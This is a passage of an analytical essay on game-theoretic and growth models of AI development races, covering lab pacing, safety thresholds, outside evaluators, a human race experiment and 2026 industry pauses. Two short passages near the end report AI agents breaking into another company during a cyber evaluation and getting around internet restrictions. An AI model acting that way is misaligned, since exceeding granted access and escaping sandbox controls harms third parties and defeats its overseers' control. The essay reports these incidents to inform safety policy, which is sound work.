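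The risk figures are also judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied both the 75% and the assumption that a strict safety regime would reduce it to 40%, which determines how much a month of safety research is worth. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. When the risk is below about 11.8%, laboratories in the model would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest, so the model can't reproduce the race it assumes. The survey medians fall in that range, though they aren't directly comparable because the answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

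The fit also fails if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. When the same danger falls within fewer months, each month spent at a dangerous level carries more risk, and moving through that level quickly avoids more of it. With $\kappa$ held at its original value, laboratories facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race as fast as they can. Gan's explanation of the race still holds in these cases, but the comparison of 18 months with 69 does not.

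The model also leaves out revenue from customers, which is a larger gap for anyone interested in economic gain. In the baseline, 45% of computing power serves customers, yet laboratories earn nothing from it. Real companies lose revenue when they move chips from customers to research, which would slow them down, but a better model also attracts more customers, which would speed them up. The common rule ignores customers too and maximises the laboratories' joint profits, so 69 months is not the speed a planner would choose. A planner would weigh the output lost by waiting against the lives that moving faster could cost in a catastrophe.

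Even so, as long as delay makes AI safer, a company that can win customers from its rivals and bears only part of the danger will move faster than it would if the companies set the pace together. This inequality follows from three lines of algebra and doesn't depend on the forecasts.

### Growth models with competing developers

The prize in all these models is a fixed sum, whereas growth models can show where it comes from and how long it lasts. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two blocs of countries to examine when an early lead in AI becomes permanent. The lead can grow because better AI spreads through the leader's economy faster, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation by the other bloc narrows the lead.

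A simplified case shows how a small change in one number can decide whether a lead shrinks or grows. Suppose imitation closes 10% of the gap in AI quality and 10% of the gap in its use each year. If each 1% gap in one adds 0.08 percentage points a year to the gap in the other, a lead that is equal in both shrinks by 2% a year. If it adds 0.12 points, the lead grows by 2% a year indefinitely. Arriving first wins a temporary profit if the lead shrinks, but if the lead grows, arriving first could be worth almost any risk to a leader who cared only about being ahead. Sytsma finds both kinds of outcome across thousands of simulations and doesn't claim to know which is more likely.

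Neither bloc in that model chooses how fast to go, though, because saving rates are fixed and the equations for the gaps describe behaviour without deriving it from anyone's aims. The model also assumes that AI stays under control. Models that include growth, danger and rivals who choose their own speed are very rare. The clearest attempt, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), is a student's unfinished draft that places the teams from *Racing to the Precipice* in Jones's model of growth and extinction risk.

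In Currie's race, the leader uses just enough AI to make the follower give up. Jones's planner stops when $v$, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, reaches $g/d$. With $b$ as the share of consumption the loser forfeits, $\Delta$ as the leader's advantage in years of AI use, and $d$ as the hazard rate, the leader stops instead at

$$v = \frac{-\ln(1-b)}{1-e^{-d\Delta}}.$$

If we add a race to Jones's example of 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate, and the loser forfeits 30% while the leader has an advantage of 1.8 years, the race stops at 20 instead of 10, after 139 years of AI use instead of 40. The chance of survival falls from 67% to 25%, and everyone would have been better off without AI. According to Currie, an advantage of 3.6 years would be enough to remove the problem, because the leader could choose the planner's level and still win.

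That last figure is much too optimistic. The draft's calculation includes the extra danger from more AI when a follower overtakes, but leaves out the extra growth. At the planner's stopping point, the growth from slightly more AI almost exactly offsets the danger, so overtaking leaves the follower only slightly worse off. Once the growth is included, the leader needs an advantage of about 29 years. With an advantage of 1.8 years, the racers use AI for about 240 years and have a 9% chance of survival.

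Another result that holds up after this correction is that faster growth from AI makes the race less intense, contrary to the usual story about economic gain. Growth enriches the loser as well as the winner, which makes both more cautious, as in Jones's model. Currie doubts that this would persuade a country that fears domination by its rival. The result also depends on the loser consuming a fixed fraction of what the winner consumes, however large the gains become. If the winner could keep everything, faster growth would no longer make either side more cautious.

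In a second model, Currie lets two countries choose how much of their output to spend on computing power and on safety, and the first to accumulate enough computing power builds AGI. This takes around seven years at 2% of GDP and around five at 4%. Because the countries' spending determines when AGI arrives, the model explicitly links the gain from AGI to how fast they build it. AGI arrives sooner than a planner would want and carries more risk. The leader can discourage its rival by spending more on computing power, which makes catching up more expensive, or by spending more on safety, which makes losing less frightening. But output stays constant until AGI arrives and then grows by 20% a year, so AI earns nothing before then that could fund further investment.

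## Whether rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each laboratory sets its speed once, so slowing down alone achieves little. But if laboratories can watch each other and change course, one laboratory's slowdown may also slow its rivals. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and work out why laboratories with these preferences might still fail to stop.

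### When a firm stops

Two firms in the model advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Only development is dangerous, so once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

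Let $\pi$ be a firm's yearly profit, $\pi'$ the rate at which further development raises it, $r$ the discount rate and $\lambda$ the hazard rate. A firm that stops now earns $\pi$ a year for ever, which is worth $\pi/r$. Suppose it instead develops for a short time $dt$ while its rival stands still. It earns $\pi\,dt$ in the meantime and then, if it survives, a slightly higher profit for ever. Compared with stopping now, it gains

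$$\pi\,dt + \bigl[1-(r+\lambda)\,dt\bigr]\frac{\pi+\pi'dt}{r} - \frac{\pi}{r} \;=\; \frac{\pi}{r}\left(\frac{\pi'}{\pi}-\lambda\right)dt.$$

The firm therefore continues as long as $\pi'/\pi$, its proportional profit gain, exceeds the hazard rate. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison because the firm keeps earning while it develops. If development raises profit by 30% a year, the firm accepts any hazard rate up to 30%. Jones's planner, who values a year of life at six years of consumption, would accept at most 5% for the same growth.

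### How far competition carries the technology

The proportional gain is usually larger when a firm can also take customers from its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own technology raises the value of the prize by 30% a year. Two level firms share the market equally, and a firm that pulls ahead gains customers at a rate that adds another 50 points to its profit growth. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and itself grows at 40% a year. The paper's formulas then give these stopping points, if one unit of the model's time is a year:

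| Who decides when to stop | Years of development | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms bound to stop together | 1.0 | 30% | 22% |
| A firm whose rival never got started | 1.9 | 43% | 44% |
| Two level firms, each comparing its own gain with the hazard | 3.5 | 80% | 78% |

If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, every equilibrium lies between the last two rows. (An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm can improve on by changing its own plan.)

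The upper limit holds because a firm that stops at 3.5 years knows its rival will stop too, since the hazard then outweighs anything the rival could gain by continuing alone. Neither firm therefore needs to go further. The lower limit holds because a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to continue in this model, so the last firm still developing goes at least as far as a firm with no active rival. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for this example, both firms stop at the upper limit. Joint profits would be highest at one year, because the 50 points from winning customers are pure business stealing.

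The upper limit can disappear if the technology stays dangerous after development stops, which is the state risk discussed earlier. A firm can't escape that risk by stopping, so it considers only how much further development would add to it. Its rule becomes

$$\text{continue while}\quad \frac{\pi'}{\pi} > \frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda'$ is the rate at which the hazard rises. In the example the right side can never exceed 40%, however dangerous the technology becomes, while level firms gain 80%. They never reach a point where either is willing to stop. A higher but steady danger even prolongs the race, because firms that will probably be destroyed anyway have less to lose.

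### Stops that rivals notice late

A company that halts a training run may have trouble proving it. If its rival learns of the halt only after a random delay, the company that stopped falls behind during that delay, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing AI.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. A firm's own development raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's lowers it by 25%, the discount rate is 10% and the hazard rate is 100% a year. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing for ever is worth 1.2, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.7. With $\alpha$ as the effect of a firm's own development and $\beta$ as the effect of its rival's, racing for ever can be an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

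$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\,\alpha}.$$

Here the limit is 15 years. Rivals surely learn about each other sooner than that, so late detection alone is a poor explanation for such a dangerous race. It is a better explanation for a milder race. The limit falls to two years if the two effects are 30% and 10%, the discount rate is 25% and the hazard rate is 35%.

Even when each firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it would rather stop second, because it gains a little extra lead before it finds out. Both may therefore continue past the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

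### Rivals who may never stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival will continue whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", although a company that believed there was no danger would behave the same way.

In the very dangerous example, with an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that never ends, even if both firms are rational. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop at once or never stop. Above 17%, a firm that expects its rival to hold out does better by stopping first. The probability that two rational firms race forever then falls quickly as each becomes more confident that the other is rational, and it is at most 4% when each thinks the other has a 50% chance of being rational.

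The firms need very little trust in each other here because stopping together is worth eight times as much as racing. In the milder example, racing harms the firms less, so each has to be at least 56% sure that its rival is rational, even if a stop becomes known within six months on average.

Faster news can also make stopping harder. Suppose each firm in the dangerous example thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, rational firms can still agree to stop on the same day. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and neither ever gets that proof. If it takes less than seven months, a firm gains by stopping first because its rival would respond so quickly.

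### Pacing behind a safety threshold

Companies can also slow down without stopping for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a draft from September, lets two firms choose any speed between a pause and full speed and change it whenever they like. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. Development is safe as long as the leading firm stays at or below the threshold, and above it both firms face a hazard rate of $\lambda$. With $A_i$ as a firm's own capability and $A_j$ as its rival's, yearly profit is

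$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}, \qquad \alpha > \beta > 0.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6, $\beta$ is 0.4, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and the discount rate is 25%. Two firms that pace along the threshold see their profits grow by 10% a year in safety. If both race, profits grow by 20% a year until disaster strikes. In years of current profit, the two paths are worth

$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

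Pacing is worth more when $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, which is 10% here. But a firm whose rival races regardless has to make a different comparison. Slowing to the safe speed costs it $(1-g)\alpha$, or 30 points of profit growth, because the rival keeps advancing either way. Racing is therefore its best reply until the hazard rate reaches 30%. The two cutoffs give three ranges:

| Hazard rate | In the example | What firms can sustain |
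|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 10% | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 10% to 30% | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 30% | Pacing only |

(If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

At a hazard rate of 20%, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 4. Both prefer to pace, but both race if each expects the other to. The width of this middle range is $(1-g)\beta$, the growth that each firm loses because its rival races. Without business stealing, the range would disappear, and firms would pace whenever doing so was more profitable for both.

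The lowest range of hazard rates is probably the most worrying for people outside the firms. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the firms race and the chance of disaster within ten years is 39%. No agreement to slow down can hold, because racing is more profitable for the firms than slowing down together. But this calculation counts only their lost profits. A planner who also counted lives would slow down at a much lower hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain if firms care about even some of society's losses.

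Faster safety progress makes racing harder to sustain in this model. If the threshold rises at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs fall to 4% and 12%, and racing is no longer self-sustaining at a hazard rate of 20%. Laboratories in Gan's model respond to more safety research by speeding up, but in this model faster safety progress raises the speed at which firms can safely develop, so they gain less from racing.

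Suppose both firms are already above the threshold at the 20% hazard rate. They will pause if safety can catch up within about two years, but if it needs longer, they do better to keep racing. A firm that is ahead must also give up its lead, because the two can pace together only after its rival catches up. If the lead is large, the firm may prefer to keep racing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

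AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which a firm can't see its rival's progress. Each firm paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races forever once it sees the rival has cheated. A firm that cheats can race undetected for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it gains even after its rival responds.

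In the example, pacing fails at any lag when the hazard rate is below 10%. It survives a lag of up to eight months at 12% and about 3.6 years at 20%, and from 30% upwards it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal research. This would help most when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

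In this version, however, a hidden model creates no danger until its release. That assumption is hard to reconcile with what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to a report the research organisation METR published in August. If internal models can cause a disaster, a rival that cheats faces the extra danger immediately, which makes cheating less attractive, but the other rival is also exposed without knowing it.

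Both papers also assume that the firms agree on the danger. If two companies disagreed about where the safety threshold lay, each could believe that it was keeping to a safe pace while the other was racing.

### Rival states

Governments find it harder to slow down together because no court can enforce an agreement between them. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's skill can make a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, studies how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models choices over time, so a state that waits can learn more about a risky technology but may lose its chance to be first.

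A government might also try to slow the race by making computing power more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), find that this makes evenly matched rivals safer only if capability increases faster with computing power than safety does. Otherwise, higher prices reduce safety more than they reduce capability.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a working paper first posted in 2025, argues that a larger shared catastrophe doesn't deter either side from going first. Let $V$ be the value of AGI, $q$ the chance that it is safe, $D$ the damage to each state if it isn't, $I$ the cost of deployment and $S$ the loser's share of the value. The state that deploys first and the state that comes second expect

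$$\text{first: } (1-S)\,qV-(1-q)D-I \qquad\qquad \text{second: } S\,qV-(1-q)D.$$

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. A state prefers to go first whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,q}.$$

Suppose AGI is worth \$400 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser, deployment costs \$100 billion, the chance of safety is 80%, and a catastrophe would cost each state \$2 trillion. A state that goes first loses \$180 billion on average, but one that comes second loses \$400 billion. Each state therefore wants to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls this range of values the "suicide region". It widens as the cost of a catastrophe rises, because that lowers the expected payoff from deployment without changing the difference between going first and coming second.

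The damage cancels out of a state's decision only if its rival is certain to deploy. If the state thinks that nobody might deploy if it waits, it has to weigh the damage again. In the example, the state should go first only if it thinks its rival is more than 45% likely to deploy. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage. In their model, states choose whether to start racing, whereas Tan assumes that the race is already under way. Which model fits depends on whether each government thinks its rival can still be persuaded to stop.

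Beliefs about safety can strengthen the incentive to race. Suppose each state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Each then believes that deploying first would prevent \$200 billion of expected damage to itself. That is twice the cost of deployment, so each would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Under these beliefs, a larger possible catastrophe gives each state more reason to hurry.

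Tan proposes sharing the prize and imposing liability for unsafe deployment. In the example with equal safety, the loser would have to receive about 44% of the value before states stopped deploying at an expected loss. A government that feared domination by its rival would probably not trust a promise to hand over that much.

None of these models derives the national gain from economic growth. Tan lets $V$ follow a random path, but the result depends only on the value of AGI when a state could deploy it, not on the path. The state models above also take the value of winning as given, so they can show how a larger prize would affect a race but not how large the prize is. Sytsma's model of two blocs calculates the income gain from a lead, but it doesn't let the blocs choose their speed.

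### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that rivals calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and paid a larger immediate reward. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a bonus worth £2.

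A winner could also lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Mutual restraint was therefore clearly better for the players only in the 60% and 90% groups.

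After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group, 56% in the 60% group and 56% in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (a standardised effect of 0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally small). Players in the 10% group, which was added later, were less careful than those in the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

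The clearest pattern was imitation. In a statistical model without interaction terms, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. This resembles the firms that slow down only as long as their rival does. But the analysis was exploratory, and each choice depended on everything earlier in the race, so the result doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

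The experiment gives weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take more risks, though the effect may well be real. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. In the model without interactions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

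The experiment also can't show how people behave when one competitor's mistake could ruin everyone, because a player who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings. It involved small sums and short races between strangers, and company boards could behave quite differently.

### What developers did in 2026

Some of what developers did in 2026 looks like racing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 24 February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. This partly matches the pacing strategy in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the leader waits and a firm that is behind always races. But under that strategy two evenly matched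 firms also slow down together, which a company that pauses only when it has a clear lead wouldn't do.

Other actions look like restraint. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

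These pauses were costly, but they followed security failures at the companies themselves. A firm whose own hazard rate has risen above its profit gain would stop regardless of what its rivals did. It would also have other reasons to stop that the models leave out, such as lawsuits, government investigations and customers who don't want a system that attacks other companies. Google also didn't wait for OpenAI, and announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September while OpenAI was still dealing with the latest incident.

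Companies also called for slowing down together. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement in favour of developing the tools needed to pace frontier AI. On 12 September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

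Evaluators would address hidden progress and could make companies more confident that a rival's slowdown was real. The outside audits in the White House accord of 29 September might also help, although the accord is voluntary. In Fudenberg and Koh's lowest range of risk, even perfect information about rivals wouldn't be enough to make companies slow down.

Companies in the middle range would ask for a joint slowdown while continuing to release models, much as these did. But a company that saw little danger might make the same request to reassure the public or influence future rules. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from competition. The motives for fast development are just as hard to identify, because a company that hurries may want the prize, see little danger or trust itself more than its rivals.

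To tell these motives apart, an outsider would need to know how much danger each company expects and how much profit it thinks another month of development would bring. A company's response to a rival's verified slowdown would reveal more than its public statements. A company that slowed down too had probably been kept from doing it earlier by fear of that rival, while one that sped up was more likely trying to get ahead.
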